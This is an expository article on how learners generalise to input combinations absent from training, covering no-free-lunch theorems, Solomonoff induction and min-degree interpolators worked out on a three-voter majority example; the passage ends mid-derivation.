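# Generalisation on the unseen: when a learner can be right on input combinations absent from training

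## What it means to leave part of the input domain out of training

In supervised machine learning, a learner such as a neural network receives inputs with their correct outputs and adjusts itself until it reproduces those outputs. It generalises when it also produces correct outputs for inputs it never received. Most of the theory deals with new inputs that come from the same source as the training inputs. Generalisation on the unseen is harder because some part of the possible inputs never occurs in training. The learner's answers on that part depend on more than the training data, and the question is when they can still be correct.

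### The ordinary guarantee

For new inputs from the same source, learning theory has had a good answer since the 1980s. Aaronson, Lee and Li (2026), in *Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, restate it as follows. Fix a probability distribution D over inputs, a correct yes/no rule f, and a class H of candidate rules that includes f. Draw m training inputs independently from D. Suppose m is at least

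C · VCdim(H)/ε · log(1/(δε)),

where C is a constant and VCdim(H), the VC dimension, measures how rich the class is (it is the size of the largest set of inputs on which the class can produce every possible pattern of answers). Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, every candidate that fits all the training examples agrees with f on all but a fraction ε of inputs, as D measures fractions.

If D gives some region of inputs probability zero, mistakes in that region add nothing to the error. Aaronson and colleagues illustrate this with a network that learns to tell photos of cats from photos of dogs. In every training photo, the top-left pixel is red. Two rules fit this data. The first identifies the animal correctly whatever the pixel's colour. The second does so when the pixel is red but gives the opposite answer when it is yellow. Both have zero error under D, so the theorem applies equally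 to both, even though the second is wrong on every photo with a yellow pixel. Nobody seriously expects a real network to learn the second rule, but the theorem gives no reason to rule it out.

The guarantee can tolerate some difference between the training and test distributions. If every event with test probability at least ε has at least ρ times that probability in training, the same proof works with ερ in place of ε. So if some kind of photo makes up 10% of the test data and 1% of the training data, the learner needs roughly ten times as many examples. If it makes up only 0.01% of the training data, the learner needs roughly a thousand times as many. If it is absent from training, ρ is zero and no number of examples is enough. Aaronson and colleagues concede that this extension leaves out most of the cases people care about in practice.

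### Missing by chance and missing by rule

An input can be absent from a training set because it happened not to be drawn or because it could not be drawn. For example, 100,000 uniform draws from the 1,048,576 possible 20-bit inputs miss about 91% of them. The ordinary guarantee still applies, because any of these inputs could have been drawn and the sample is representative of the missing ones too. But if the source of the training data only produces inputs whose first bit is 1, the other half of the inputs, 524,288 in total, will be missing however many draws are made.

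*Learning to Extrapolate* (2023) names three kinds of generalisation. "Out-of-sample" generalisation concerns fresh draws from the training distribution. "Out-of-distribution" covers any difference between the training and test distributions. "Out-of-support" is the special case in which test inputs fall where the training distribution puts no probability. A region excluded from training by a rule is out-of-support, and the usual remedies for a change of distribution mostly don't apply to it. According to *Extrapolation in Statistical Learning with Extreme Value Theory* (2026), these remedies typically require data from the test distribution, a test distribution that stays inside the support of the training distribution, or assumptions about causal structure. A missing region violates the second condition, and someone who has only the training data cannot meet the first, so they must rely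 on assumptions. *Towards Understanding Extrapolation* (2025) calls the problem ill-posed without some assumption that connects the two regions.

Inputs can be missing from training by chance or because a rule excludes them, and the two are harder to tell apart when inputs are real-valued. *A causal framework for distribution generalization* (2020) points out that even when the distribution covers the whole number line, a finite sample lies within a bounded range, and predicting outside that range requires constraints on the kind of function allowed. The distinction is clearer with bits. In *Generalization on the Unseen, Logic Reasoning and Degree Curriculum*, Abbe, Bengio and colleagues (2024) study sparse targets, where the correct output depends on a few of the input bits, while the total number of bits (the ambient dimension) may be large. They exclude certain combinations of those few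 bits from training. In one experiment with 40 bits, they exclude every input in which two particular bits are both −1, which is a quarter of all inputs, and draw 32,768 samples from the 800 billion or so that remain. Nearly all the permitted inputs are therefore missing by chance, but the sample is still large enough for the models to get them right.

One should expect such gaps in arithmetic and logic. Natural images occupy a small, well-sampled part of all possible pixel arrays, and most strings of letters are not text. But in arithmetic, as Abbe and colleagues observe, almost any combination of symbols is a valid input, and inputs may have no fixed length. Pushkin, Berthier and Abbe (2024), in *On the Minimal Degree Bias in Generalization on the Unseen for non-Boolean Functions*, describe "holes" in the sampled domain and give length as the typical example. However densely one samples,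 the training inputs have a maximum length, and longer inputs exist. Abbe and colleagues also give the example of a network that learns a voting scheme from a polarised group of voters and then has to apply it to an unpolarised one.

A region of the input domain is missing from training only when a limit in how people collect or generate the data excludes it, such as a maximum length or a group of voters who never split in a certain way. A large domain alone doesn't create such a gap. There are about 10²⁰ pairs of ten-digit numbers, and a uniform sample of additions would miss nearly all of them, but only by chance.

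### Target, interpolator, prior

The *target function* is the rule that gives the correct output for every possible input. The *seen domain* is the set of inputs that can occur in training, and the *unseen domain*, or *holdout*, is the set of all other inputs. An *interpolator* is any function that agrees with the target on the whole seen domain. In the pixel example, the photos with a red top-left pixel are the seen domain, and both rules are interpolators. The target is also an interpolator, usually one of a great many, and the training data cannot distinguish it from the others.

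Training nevertheless ends with one particular function. A learner's *prior*, or *inductive bias*, is whatever makes it arrive at one interpolator rather than another, independently of the data. It can come from the architecture, the training procedure, an added penalty or tasks the learner has trained on before. A penalty added to the training loss to express such a preference is called a *regulariser*. One example is a term that grows whenever shuffling the input bits changes the output.

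An *implicit bias* is a prior that nobody wrote down and that comes from the architecture and the training procedure. Consider a model whose output is a weighted sum of fixed features, with more features than training examples, so that many settings of the weights fit the data perfectly. Gradient descent trains the model by repeatedly moving the weights in the direction that lowers the loss. If it starts with all weights at zero and uses squared loss, it ends at the perfect fit with the smallest sum of squared weights, even though nothing in the code explicitly penalises large weights.

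Which interpolator is simplest depends on the encoding, so a good prior cannot be defined by simplicity alone. Aaronson and colleagues relate this to an old problem from the philosopher Nelson Goodman. Something is "grue" if it is green until 1 January 2030 and blue thereafter. Every emerald observed so far supports "emeralds are grue" as well as it supports "emeralds are green". Green sounds simpler, but in a language whose basic colour words are "grue" and "bleen" (the reverse), the definition of "green" would need a date. Similarly, one could set up a network's parameters so that the rule that switches depending on the pixel is easy to express and the plain cat-or-dog rule is awkward.

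Their own proposal is to take the input features as given and prefer rules that use few of them. They prove that if the training and test distributions agree on the features that the target and the learned rule use, low error on the training distribution carries over to the test distribution, even if the other features change. This covers the pixel example, provided the learner has settled on a rule that ignores the pixel. It does not help when the missing combinations involve the bits that the target depends on, as in the setup of Abbe and colleagues.

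### The formal definition

Abbe and colleagues introduced generalisation on the unseen (GOTU) in a 2023 conference paper and extended it in the 2024 version. They define it in two stages, the first of which lets the training and test distributions differ. The m training inputs come from a distribution μ₁ and are labelled with the target f, and the test input is a fresh draw from a distribution μ₂. A learning algorithm has (μ₁, μ₂, m, ε)-generalisation if its expected loss on that fresh input is at most ε. When μ₁ = μ₂, this is ordinary same-distribution testing.

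The second stage goes to an extreme. Let Ω be the set of all inputs and U the unseen domain. Training covers Ω∖U, everything outside U, and testing draws on all of Ω. Assume further that the training error is exactly zero on the whole of Ω∖U, for instance because the training set contains every input in it. Only U can then contribute any error, and the definition becomes

GOTU(f, f̃, U) = E[ ℓ( f̃(X), f(X) ) ], with X uniform on U.

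Here f̃ is the function the algorithm produces after training on all of Ω∖U, and ℓ is the loss, which is the squared difference in most work on this problem. The error on the unseen is the average loss over the unseen domain once the learner has fitted the seen domain perfectly.

The reason for going to this extreme is that it strips the problem down. Statistical learning theory traditionally splits a learner's error into three parts: approximation error (the model cannot express a good enough function), estimation error (the sample was too small or unlucky) and optimisation error (training failed to find the good function). With the complete seen domain as training set, there is no sample to be unlucky with. With a model rich enough to fit all of it, lack of capacity cannot explain a mistake on the seen domain, and in the cases that Abbe and colleagues analyse, the model could have represented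 the target on U as well. What is left is which interpolator the training procedure reaches. If the answers on U are wrong, the prior is to blame. (Some randomness survives, since training may start from random weights.)

Abbe and colleagues warn that on the unseen domain "all bets are off for generalization" unless something in the algorithm favours the right answer. They also acknowledge that their setting is idealised. Some of their experiments use a large sample of the seen domain in place of the whole, and their definition weights all unseen inputs equally, which is natural for logic and arithmetic but less so elsewhere. The more serious limitation is probably that a real data set thought to lack a pattern may contain it a few times in a million. The stretched guarantee above then applies again, though it requires an enormous amount of data. Results about strict absence are therefore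 at best a guide to very rare patterns, and they become less reliable as the data set grows.

GOTU averages error over the unseen domain alone, but other definitions average over all inputs, which changes the figures. *Learning to Reason with Neural Networks* (Abbe, Bengio and colleagues, 2022), the forerunner of the GOTU work, averages half the squared error over all inputs. Suppose the target outputs the first bit, x₁, which is always 1 in training, and the learner ends up always answering 1. On the unseen half, where x₁ is −1, the squared error is 4. Averaged over all inputs it is 2, and the 2022 convention halves that to 1. The ratio between the two averages grows as the unseen domain shrinks, reaching eight when one pattern of three bits is missing. The 2024 paper itself uses both conventions, since its bound for inputs longer than those in training averages over all inputs.

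### Boolean functions as polynomials

To say which interpolator a network has picked, one needs a way of writing interpolators down. For functions of bits the standard tool is the Fourier–Walsh expansion. Let each bit be +1 or −1. Any function of d such bits is then a weighted sum of products of bits:

f(x) = Σ f̂(T) · χ_T(x),

where T runs over all subsets of the d positions, χ_T(x) is the product of the bits in T (the empty product being 1), and the weight f̂(T) is the average of f(x)·χ_T(x) over all 2^d inputs. No bit ever appears squared, because the square of ±1 is 1. The expansion is also unique. *Analysis of Boolean Functions* (2012), a set of workshop notes, gets this from a count: there are 2^d products, and the functions on d bits form a space of exactly 2^d dimensions.

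Take the majority of three votes, which outputs whichever of +1 and −1 occurs more often. Its expansion is

Maj(x₁, x₂, x₃) = (x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − x₁x₂x₃)/2.

If all three votes are +1, the sum is 3 and the product is 1, so the formula gives (3 − 1)/2 = 1. If the votes are +1, −1, −1, the sum is −1 and the product is +1, so it gives (−1 − 1)/2 = −1. Both results match the majority. Without the product term, three votes of +1 would give 1.5. The weights follow from the averaging rule. The first vote agrees with the majority on six of the eight inputs and disagrees on two, so the weight of x₁ is (6 − 2)/8 = 1/2. The product of all three votes agrees with the majority only on the two unanimous inputs, so its weight is (2 − 6)/8 = −1/2.

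The *degree* of a function is the size of the largest product with a non-zero weight. *Spectral Concentration and Learning* (Bun, 2022) gives the examples of a constant, which has degree 0, and a single bit, which has degree 1. Three-bit majority has degree 3. The parity of d bits is the product of all of them, so it has degree d, the highest possible, and flipping any one bit flips its value. Degree plays much the same role for functions of bits as frequency does for sound waves.

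Degree is a property of a function on the whole domain, so two functions that both fit the training data exactly may have very different degrees. O'Donnell's textbook *Analysis of Boolean Functions* expands the maximum of two bits as (1 + x₁ + x₂ − x₁x₂)/2, which has degree 2. It equals −1 when both bits are −1 and +1 otherwise. If training omits the input (−1, −1), the maximum is +1 on all three remaining inputs, so the constant function 1, of degree 0, fits just as well. A learner whose prior favours low degree will therefore answer +1 on the missing input, where the correct answer is −1.

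## A function table with missing entries

A table can hold any function on a finite set of inputs, with one row for each input and the correct output beside it. Training reveals some rows and leaves the others blank. For the maximum of two bits, with the row (−1, −1) blank, there are two ways to complete the table with ±1, and only one of them is right. Tables with more blank rows have far more completions, but half of them put +1 in any given blank row and half put −1, so nobody can expect a learner to be right on that row unless it has a prior.

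### The count

Suppose the table has n rows, each output is one of k values, and training includes m of the rows. An interpolator must have the right output in those m rows and can have any output in the other n − m. Each blank row can be filled independently in k ways, so there are k^(n−m) interpolators. If we fix the output in one blank row, the other n − m − 1 blank rows are still free, so k^(n−m−1) interpolators have that output in that row. This number is the same for every output, so for each blank row the interpolators divide equally among the k possible outputs.

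*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) uses this count as the simplest of the *no-free-lunch theorems*, a family of results about learning without assumptions. A learner whose answers depend only on the training data answers the same way whichever interpolator is the target, since the data are the same. Whatever it answers in a blank row, it is right for exactly 1/k of the possible targets. Randomising doesn't help, because a learner that gives the k answers with probabilities p₁ to p_k has an average success over the possible targets of (p₁ + … + p_k)/k, which is again 1/k. Anyone who expects a better average than 1/k must think some interpolators are more likely than others, for a reason that doesn't come from the data.

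### Three observations modulo 19

Ebtekar and colleagues work through an example that uses the integers from 0 to 18 with arithmetic modulo 19, so numbers wrap around and 18 + 1 = 0. The target function f takes one of these numbers and returns one of them. The training data include f(4) = 4, f(8) = 8 and f(11) = 11, and the task is to find f(0).

Sixteen rows are blank, so 19¹⁶ functions fit, about 288 quintillion. Each of the nineteen possible values of f(0) has 19¹⁵ of them, about 15 quintillion. Most people would nevertheless answer 0, on the strength of the rule f₁(x) = x. A rival is

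f₂(x) = x + (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11) = x³ − 4x² − 6x + 9 (mod 19).

The added product is zero at 4, 8 and 11, so f₂ agrees with f₁ on all three observations. At 0 the product is −352, which is 9 modulo 19, so f₂(0) = 9.

The same method can produce any other answer. Multiplying the added product by a constant c makes the value at 0 equal to 9c. As c runs from 0 to 18, 9c takes each of the nineteen values exactly once, because 19 is prime. So even assuming that the target is a polynomial of degree at most 3 leaves nineteen candidates, one for each possible answer.

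The function f₁ is one of the 19² = 361 straight lines a₁x + a₀, and f₂ is one of the 361 functions of the form x³ − 4x² + a₁x + a₀. Both classes are much smaller than the class of all 19⁴ = 130,321 polynomials of degree at most 3, and a small class is less likely to fit the data by luck. The ordinary guarantee for small classes applies equally to both, so class size is no reason to prefer f₁. Ebtekar and colleagues grant that the second class may feel like a cheat, since its leading terms come from a formula built around the observations, but they ask what makes the class of lines feel less tailored. Formally the two classes are symmetric, since each does well if the target is the one of f₁ and f₂ that it contains, and badly if the target is the other.

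"Prefer the lowest degree" doesn't work as a general rule either. The paper's counterexample is f₃(x) = 10⌊x/10⌋, which is 0 for inputs below 10 and 10 for the rest. It can be described in one line, but as a polynomial modulo 19 it has ten zeros without being zero everywhere, so its degree is at least 10.

### What Bayes' rule does with the blanks

A Bayesian learner starts with a probability for every candidate function and updates these probabilities as data arrive. Suppose it starts with the same probability for all kⁿ functions, in an attempt to favour none of them. The data rule out every function that disagrees with them and leave the k^(n−m) interpolators equally probable. The probability of any given output in a blank row is then k^(n−m−1)/k^(n−m) = 1/k. In the example, the probability that f(0) = 0 is 1/19 both before the first observation and after the third. It would still be 1/19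 if the training data included every other row.

The same thing happens, less visibly, with any other prior. Bayes' rule multiplies a function's prior probability by the probability of the data under that function. When the target has no noise, that probability is 1 for an interpolator and 0 for every other function, so the data don't change the odds between two interpolators. Someone who starts out thinking f₁ is a thousand times likelier than f₂ will still think so after the three observations, and after any further observations that fit both.

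Testing hypotheses one by one has the same problem. Suppose a statistician draws an interpolator at random, tries it on some rows held back from training, and repeats until one passes. That function is right on the test rows, but its values in all other rows are still uniformly random. Ebtekar and colleagues remark that in real science, people supply the missing preference by choosing which hypotheses to test.

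### From Hume to Wolpert

In 1748 David Hume asked what justifies the belief that observed regularities will continue. Logic can't justify it, since they could stop without contradiction, and neither can past experience, since relying on it already assumes that regularities continue. Nelson Goodman's "grue" example added a different difficulty, which is that the observations always contain many regularities, and these lead to conflicting predictions.

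Philosophers disagree about whether the no-free-lunch theorems make precise Hume's problem of induction or Goodman's riddle. Lauc (2018), in *How Gruesome are the No-free-lunch Theorems for Machine Learning?*, argues that it is Goodman's riddle and that the usual attribution to Hume is a mistake. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, read the theorems as a version of the first half of Hume's argument, which is about logic. The modulo-19 example fits Lauc's reading well, since f₁ and f₂ are both regularities and the problem is that there are two. But the two readings are compatible, because the count concerns what one can deduce, and one can deduce so little because there are so many rival patterns.

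The modern results are mostly the work of David Wolpert. In an early paper, Wolpert, in *On the Connection between In-sample Testing and Generalization Error*, proved that a priori reasoning alone cannot justify any link between fitting a training set and being right outside it. Cullen Schaffer published a related "conservation law" for generalisation in 1994. The standard reference is Wolpert (1996), in *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms*. Its central notion is *off-training-set error*, which leaves out every input in the training set, so that a learner gets no credit for memorising. If π(q) is the weight of input q and h is the function the learner produces, the error is

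Σ π(q) · ℓ(h(q), f(q)) / Σ π(q),

where both sums run over the inputs q outside the training set and ℓ is the loss. When the training set contains the whole seen domain and all inputs weigh the same, this is exactly the error on the unseen.

Sterkenburg and Grünwald illustrate the result with bowls of oatmeal. Each bowl is hot or cold, bright or dull, reeking or not, which makes eight kinds, and the task is to predict which kinds taste good. Someone has tried six kinds, and the other two can turn out in four ways. Whatever a learner predicts for those two, it gets both right in one of the four cases, one right in two cases and none right in one case. Every learner therefore has the same spread of errors and gets half of these predictions right on average.

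Wolpert showed in 1996 that for any two learning algorithms there are, loosely speaking, as many targets on which the first has the lower expected off-training-set error as targets on which the second does. This holds even when one algorithm uses cross-validation, which picks the learning method that was most accurate on held-back training data, and the other uses "anti-cross-validation", which picks the least accurate.

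He also concludes that a low training error, a small VC dimension and a large training set do not together imply a low off-training-set error. This is consistent with the ordinary guarantee for small classes, one version of which holds even when the target lies outside the class. The guarantee is that, before the data arrive, a rule from a small class is unlikely to do well in training and badly on fresh draws. It does not follow that a rule which has done well in training is probably good. (The guarantee also includes the training inputs when measuring error, and Wolpert leaves them out.) If we fill in a table modulo 19 at random and reveal ten rows, the chance that any of the 361 straight lines fits them all is 19²/19¹⁰, about one in 17 billion. Even if one does, the other nine rows are still random. A good fit by a small class is therefore strong evidence only for someone who already gave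 the class a real chance of containing the target or something close to it.

The equality also depends on how one scores mistakes. It holds for zero-one loss, which counts an answer as right or wrong. In a 1995 working paper, Wolpert notes that some algorithms do have an a priori advantage under squared loss, which is usually used to measure the error on the unseen. If the missing output is +1 or −1 equally often, a learner that answers +1 has a loss of 0 in half the cases and 4 in the other half, an average of 2. A learner that answers 0 has a loss of 1 every time, which is half that average, even though its answer is never correct.

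### Learning the prior from earlier tasks

By counting alone, a learner cannot use a record of simple targets to justify a prior that favours simple targets on the next task. Ebtekar and colleagues show that the count for a single table also applies to a sequence of tasks. Suppose there are N tasks, each a complete table with n rows and k possible outputs, so that there are kⁿ possible tables. If each possible table is given a number, the sequence of tasks is a function from a task's position to its table's number, and the m tasks solved so far are its observed rows. Then k^((N−m)n) sequences fit the record, and each of the kⁿ possible tables for the next task appears in an equal share of them, k^((N−m−1)n). With tables modulo 19, there are 19¹⁹ possible tables for each task, about 2 × 10²⁴, and all of them remain possible for the next task even if a thousand past tasks all turned out to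 be straight lines.

Evolution does not get round this, even though it started from organisms that knew nothing and ended with animals that learn well. In a toy model from the same paper, each creature in an infinite population computes some fixed function modulo 19, and each day only those that return the day's input unchanged survive. The inputs on the first three days are 4, 8 and 11. If the initial population contained all functions equally, the survival rate on day four is 1 in 19, just as it was on day one. Selection, like Bayes' rule, removes the functions that fail on the inputs seen so far. The survivors can do better than chance on a new input only if the initial population contained more of some functions than others, as it would if creatures that compute simple functions arose more often.

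Learners that interpret new commands built from known words show that priors learned from other tasks can still work in practice. Their success depends on the new task resembling the old ones, and the counting argument, like the second half of Hume's argument, shows that a record of old tasks can't establish that resemblance.

### Does an average over all functions matter?

The most common objection to these theorems is that they average over every possible function, while real-world functions are not chosen at random. Sterkenburg and Grünwald cite a 1995 analysis by Rao and colleagues, who point out that uniformly random targets amount to a universe in which learning is impossible by definition. It is therefore unsurprising that all learners are equal in such a universe.

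Wolpert (2021), in *The Implications of the No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Meta-induction*, answers that the theorems do not assume that the world is uniform. The average is a tool for comparing algorithms. Someone who says that real targets are not uniform, without saying how, has given no reason to choose one algorithm over another. He adds that averaging over priors instead of targets gives a similar result, since any advantage one algorithm has under some priors is matched by a disadvantage under the rest. *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020) expresses performance as an inner product of two vectors with one entry for each possible target, so performance depends on how well the learner lines up with the targets that occur.

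Sterkenburg and Grünwald are not satisfied by the move to priors, because a uniform average over priors needs justification as much as a uniform average over targets does. They propose a weaker claim that needs no average, which is that every algorithm that works from data alone does badly in some situation where another algorithm does well. On a table, this happens when the target differs from the learner's answer in every blank row. The learner is then wrong on the whole unseen domain, while an algorithm that always outputs that target is right. This seems to be the part of the no-free-lunch literature that withstands the objections, and it is enough for studying missing regions.

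A more constructive reply is to say how the world differs from a random table. In *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) use *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest program, in some fixed language, that outputs the data. Nearly all random data are incompressible: at most one bit string in about 500,000 has a program 20 or more bits shorter than itself. They prove that if the labels in a large data set are random, no classifier with a short description can do appreciably better than guessing, even on the data it was fitted to. But using trained networks as compressors, they shrank the labels of standard image collections, and of most of the tabular data sets they tried, to well below their raw size. The models are also biased towards simplicity. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, gave much higher probability to number sequences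 with short descriptions, and so, to a degree, did untrained language models with random weights.

This is good evidence that uniform averages describe neither real data nor real networks. It helps less with a blank row. Goldblum and colleagues derive generalisation bounds for fresh inputs from the training distribution, and they explicitly treat test inputs from elsewhere as a separate question. Low complexity also fails to single out one candidate, since f₁ and f₂ both have short programs. Ebtekar and colleagues object that the evidence consists of past successes, so relying on it for the next problem assumes an answer to the second-level count.

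### The assumption as an input

Sterkenburg and Grünwald answer that most standard algorithms are not meant to work from data alone. These algorithms also need a *model*, meaning a set of candidate functions or a prior over them. A Bayesian algorithm, for example, has no output without a prior. The fair question is whether an algorithm does as well as possible relative to the model it is given, and learning theory can answer that. By that standard, cross-validation has a justification that anti-cross-validation lacks.

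In the modulo-19 table, if the model is the set of straight lines, two observations determine the function, the third agrees with it, and f(0) = 0 follows. If the model is the class x³ − 4x² + a₁x + a₀, two observations again determine the function and the third again agrees, but f(0) = 9. If the model contains all polynomials of degree at most 3, the observations do not determine f(0). In general, a model determines the answers on the unseen domain only if all its members that fit the seen domain also agree with each other on the unseen one. Whether those answers are correct depends on whether the target is in the model.

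Sterkenburg and Grünwald acknowledge that this moves the problem without removing it. Each assumption needs its own support, which can need further support in turn, without end. They still count it as progress, because people can argue about a specific assumption about oatmeal, unlike the general claim that "nature is uniform".

### Preferring short programs

In 1964, Ray Solomonoff proposed including everything a computer could predict instead of choosing a model. *Solomonoff induction* is Bayesian prediction with a mixture of all programs, in which an L-bit program has a weight of roughly 2^(−L). Rathmanner and Hutter, in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011), present it as a way around the no-free-lunch theorems by assuming that the environment has some structure, without specifying which.

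Its guarantee has a one-line proof. Let ν(x) be the probability that some rival predictor gives to the whole sequence of data x, and w the rival's weight in the mixture. The mixture's probability ξ(x) is a sum that includes the term w·ν(x), so it is at least that large. Taking logarithms,

log 1/ξ(x) ≤ log 1/ν(x) + log 1/w.

The quantity log 1/ξ(x) is the *log loss*, the penalty for giving low probability to what happened. If the rival is a 100-bit program, the mixture's total loss exceeds the rival's by about 100 bits at most, however long the sequence. A bound of this kind holds against every computable predictor at once, for any data. However, no computer can run the mixture, since doing so would require knowing which programs eventually stop producing output. No computable substitute has the same guarantee, because for any computable predictor there is a sequence on which its every prediction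 is wrong, and a second program that predicts this sequence perfectly. This argument goes back to Hilary Putnam in 1963.

The constant matters a great deal when part of the domain is missing. Suppose a 40-bit program computes the target, a 30-bit program agrees with it on the whole seen domain but differs elsewhere, and no other program carries noticeable weight. The odds are 2¹⁰ to 1 in favour of the shorter program, and seen data cannot change them. This is how a preference for short rules can lead to a shortcut. At the first unseen input where the two programs differ, the mixture assigns the right answer a probability of about 1 in 1,000 and loses 10 bits. The guarantee assumes that the learner then sees the correct answer, which rules out the shorter program and prevents further losses. On a holdout the learner sees no correct answers, so the mixture keeps assigning the right answer the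 same low probability at every input where the programs differ.

Goodman's difficulty also returns in the choice of programming language, because the cubic is the short rule if f₂ is a built-in command. Ebtekar and colleagues give the general objection that any prior is a preference for short descriptions in some language, since one can always give the shortest codes to whatever the prior makes most probable. The standard defence is that a program can include an interpreter for another language, so switching languages changes lengths by at most a constant. That may be good enough for long data sequences, but it doesn't help with a table modulo 19, because the entire table takes only about 81 bits to write out and an interpreter could easily be longer. Ebtekar and colleagues name McGregor, Herrmann, Neth and Sterkenburg as philosophers and computer scientists who have challenged Solomonoff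 induction's standing as the ideal.

### Simplicity relative to what one already knows

Their own proposal gives up on absolute simplicity. It draws on the philosopher Gerhard Schurz, who defends *meta-induction*, the strategy of following whichever available prediction method has the best record so far. Wolpert accepts that such strategies can have real guarantees, since his theorems compare algorithms in isolation and don't cover how their errors correlate. He objects that Schurz favours a particular prior, which Schurz (2023) denies in *Meta-induction as a solution to the no free lunch theorem*. The dispute hardly matters for a missing region, because a record covers only the seen domain, where f₁ and f₂ are both perfect.

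Ebtekar and colleagues keep Schurz's restriction to *accessible* methods, those that someone could actually have used. They measure the length of a program that may consult everything the predictor already has, which they call the predictor's *information vantage point*. For example, the text of *Hamlet* is long, but a reader who owns a copy needs only the title to specify it. The choice of language also stops being arbitrary, because the languages a predictor knows are part of its vantage point. Measuring from a vantage point also separates f₁ from f₂. From people's vantage point, it's easy to write a method that settles on f₁ after the single observation f(4) = 4. Nobody can single out f₂ before seeing all three observations without writing equivalent information into the method beforehand.

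Their main theorem bounds how far any rival can outperform Solomonoff induction from a given vantage point. Up to a constant, the gap in log loss is at most the information about the data that is in the rival's code but not in the vantage point. A second theorem shows that no short program, even a randomised one, can be expected to create such information from nothing. A rival can therefore do much better only if its code already contained some of that information.

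This is a better reply to the objection about languages, but it makes simplicity relative, because two predictors with different information may rank the same two rules in opposite orders without either making an error. The theorem also covers only log loss. If a predictor must commit to a single answer each time, Putnam's construction yields a sequence on which it is always wrong, while one of the two constant answers is right at least half the time. The guarantee only compares a predictor with other predictors, and Ebtekar and colleagues say they cannot be sure the predictions will be accurate. If the blank row at 0 holds a 9, a predictor that follows f₁ is wrong there, and so is every other method that had no information about that row and preferred the same rule.

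## A voting pattern that never occurs in training

Three voters decide by majority, and in every training example at least one of voters 1 and 2 votes +1, perhaps because one of them always belongs to the party that made the proposal. Training then covers six of the eight possible inputs, leaving out (−1, −1, +1) and (−1, −1, −1), for which the majority is −1. A network outputs real numbers, so infinitely many functions fit the six training inputs. Abbe and colleagues use this example to introduce their main result, that several kinds of network end up at or close to one particular function among these, which can be worked out by hand before training.

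### Polynomials that vanish on the seen domain

The product (1 − x₁)(1 − x₂) is zero whenever x₁ or x₂ is +1, so it is zero on the whole seen domain. When both are −1, it equals 4. Adding a multiple of it to the majority function therefore changes no training output, and the multiple may itself depend on the input. Every function of the form

Maj(x) + Δ(x) · (1 − x₁)(1 − x₂)

is an interpolator, whatever Δ is. On the two missing inputs it outputs −1 + 4Δ(x), so a suitable Δ produces any pair of numbers there. There are no other interpolators, since one can always choose Δ to match a given function's outputs on those two inputs.

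The same construction works for any missing region. A *vanishing polynomial* is one that is zero on every seen input. For any seen domain of ±1 bits there is a finite list of polynomials v₁, …, v_k that are all zero on the seen domain and not all zero anywhere else. The interpolators of a target f are then the functions f + Δ₁v₁ + … + Δ_kv_k. If two bits always agree in training, x₁ − x₂ vanishes. If the product of three bits is always +1, x₁x₂x₃ − 1 vanishes. If a single pattern of several bits is missing, the vanishing polynomial has one factor for each of those bits, which is 1 − x where the pattern has −1 and 1 + x where it has +1. (Algebraists call the set of all vanishing polynomials an ideal, and there are standard algorithms for finding a short list that generates it.)

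A vanishing polynomial also works as a rewriting rule. Multiplying out (1 − x₁)(1 − x₂) = 0 gives

x₁x₂ = x₁ + x₂ − 1,

which is true on every seen input and false on every missing one. Wherever a target contains x₁x₂, a learner can have x₁ + x₂ − 1 in its place without any effect on the training loss.

### Degree profile and the min-degree interpolator

Degree alone can fail to single out one interpolator. Suppose two bits always agree in training and the target is x₁ + x₂. The function 2x₁ fits just as well, and both have degree 1. Abbe and colleagues therefore use the *degree profile*, which for a function of d bits is a list of d + 1 numbers: the total squared weight on products of d bits, then on products of d − 1 bits, and so on down to the square of the constant term. The lower of two profiles is the one with the smaller entry at the highest degree where they differ. On two bits, x₁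 + x₂ has the profile (0, 2, 0) and 2x₁ has (0, 4, 0), so x₁ + x₂ is lower. Three-bit majority has the profile (1/4, 0, 3/4, 0).

The *min-degree interpolator* is the interpolator with the lowest degree profile. There is only one. Suppose two different interpolators, g and h, shared the lowest profile. Their average would also fit the training data. Write the weights of g at some degree as a vector u and those of h as a vector v. The average has squared weight

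|(u + v)/2|² = (|u|² + |v|²)/2 − |u − v|²/4

at that degree. The profiles are equal, so |u|² = |v|², and the right-hand side is |u|² − |u − v|²/4. This is less than |u|² at any degree where the weights of g and h differ, and equal to it elsewhere. The average would then have a lower profile than the lowest one, which is impossible.

In the voting example, only the values of Δ on the two missing inputs matter, so it is enough to consider Δ = a + bx₃. Multiplying out gives an interpolator with these weights:

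- x₁x₂x₃ has weight b − 1/2
- x₁x₂ has weight a, and x₁x₃ and x₂x₃ have weight −b each
- x₁ and x₂ have weight 1/2 − a each, and x₃ has weight 1/2 + b
- the constant term is a

The squared weight at degree 3 is (b − 1/2)², which is zero when b = 1/2. With b fixed, the squared weight at degree 2 is a² + 1/2, which is smallest when a = 0. The min-degree interpolator is therefore

(x₁ + x₂ + 2x₃ − x₁x₃ − x₂x₃)/2.

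Its profile is (0, 1/2, 3/2, 0). Its total squared weight is 2, twice that of majority, so it is simpler only in that its products are shorter. The interpolator with the smallest total squared weight is a different function, which outputs 0 on both missing inputs.

The general procedure is the same. An interpolator's weights depend linearly on the unknown coefficients of the Δs, so each entry of the profile is quadratic in those coefficients, and one can minimise the entries in turn. Abbe and colleagues prove that when only one pattern of bits is missing, one can skip this minimisation and replace the product of those bits wherever it occurs in the target. Substituting x₁ + x₂ − 1 for x₁x₂ in the majority formula gives the result above.

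### The answers on the missing votes

For the votes (−1, −1, +1), the min-degree interpolator outputs (−1 − 1 + 2 + 1 + 1)/2 = +1. For (−1, −1, −1), it outputs (−1 − 1 − 2 − 1 − 1)/2 = −3. The correct answer is −1 both times, so each output is off by 2 and the error on the unseen is 4. If only the sign counted, the −3 would be correct and the +1 would be wrong.

These numbers make more sense once one notices that no term of the interpolator contains both x₁ and x₂. For a given vote by voter 3, a change in voter 1's vote always has the same effect, whatever voter 2 does. The output on a missing input is therefore

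f(+1, −1, x₃) + f(−1, +1, x₃) − f(+1, +1, x₃).

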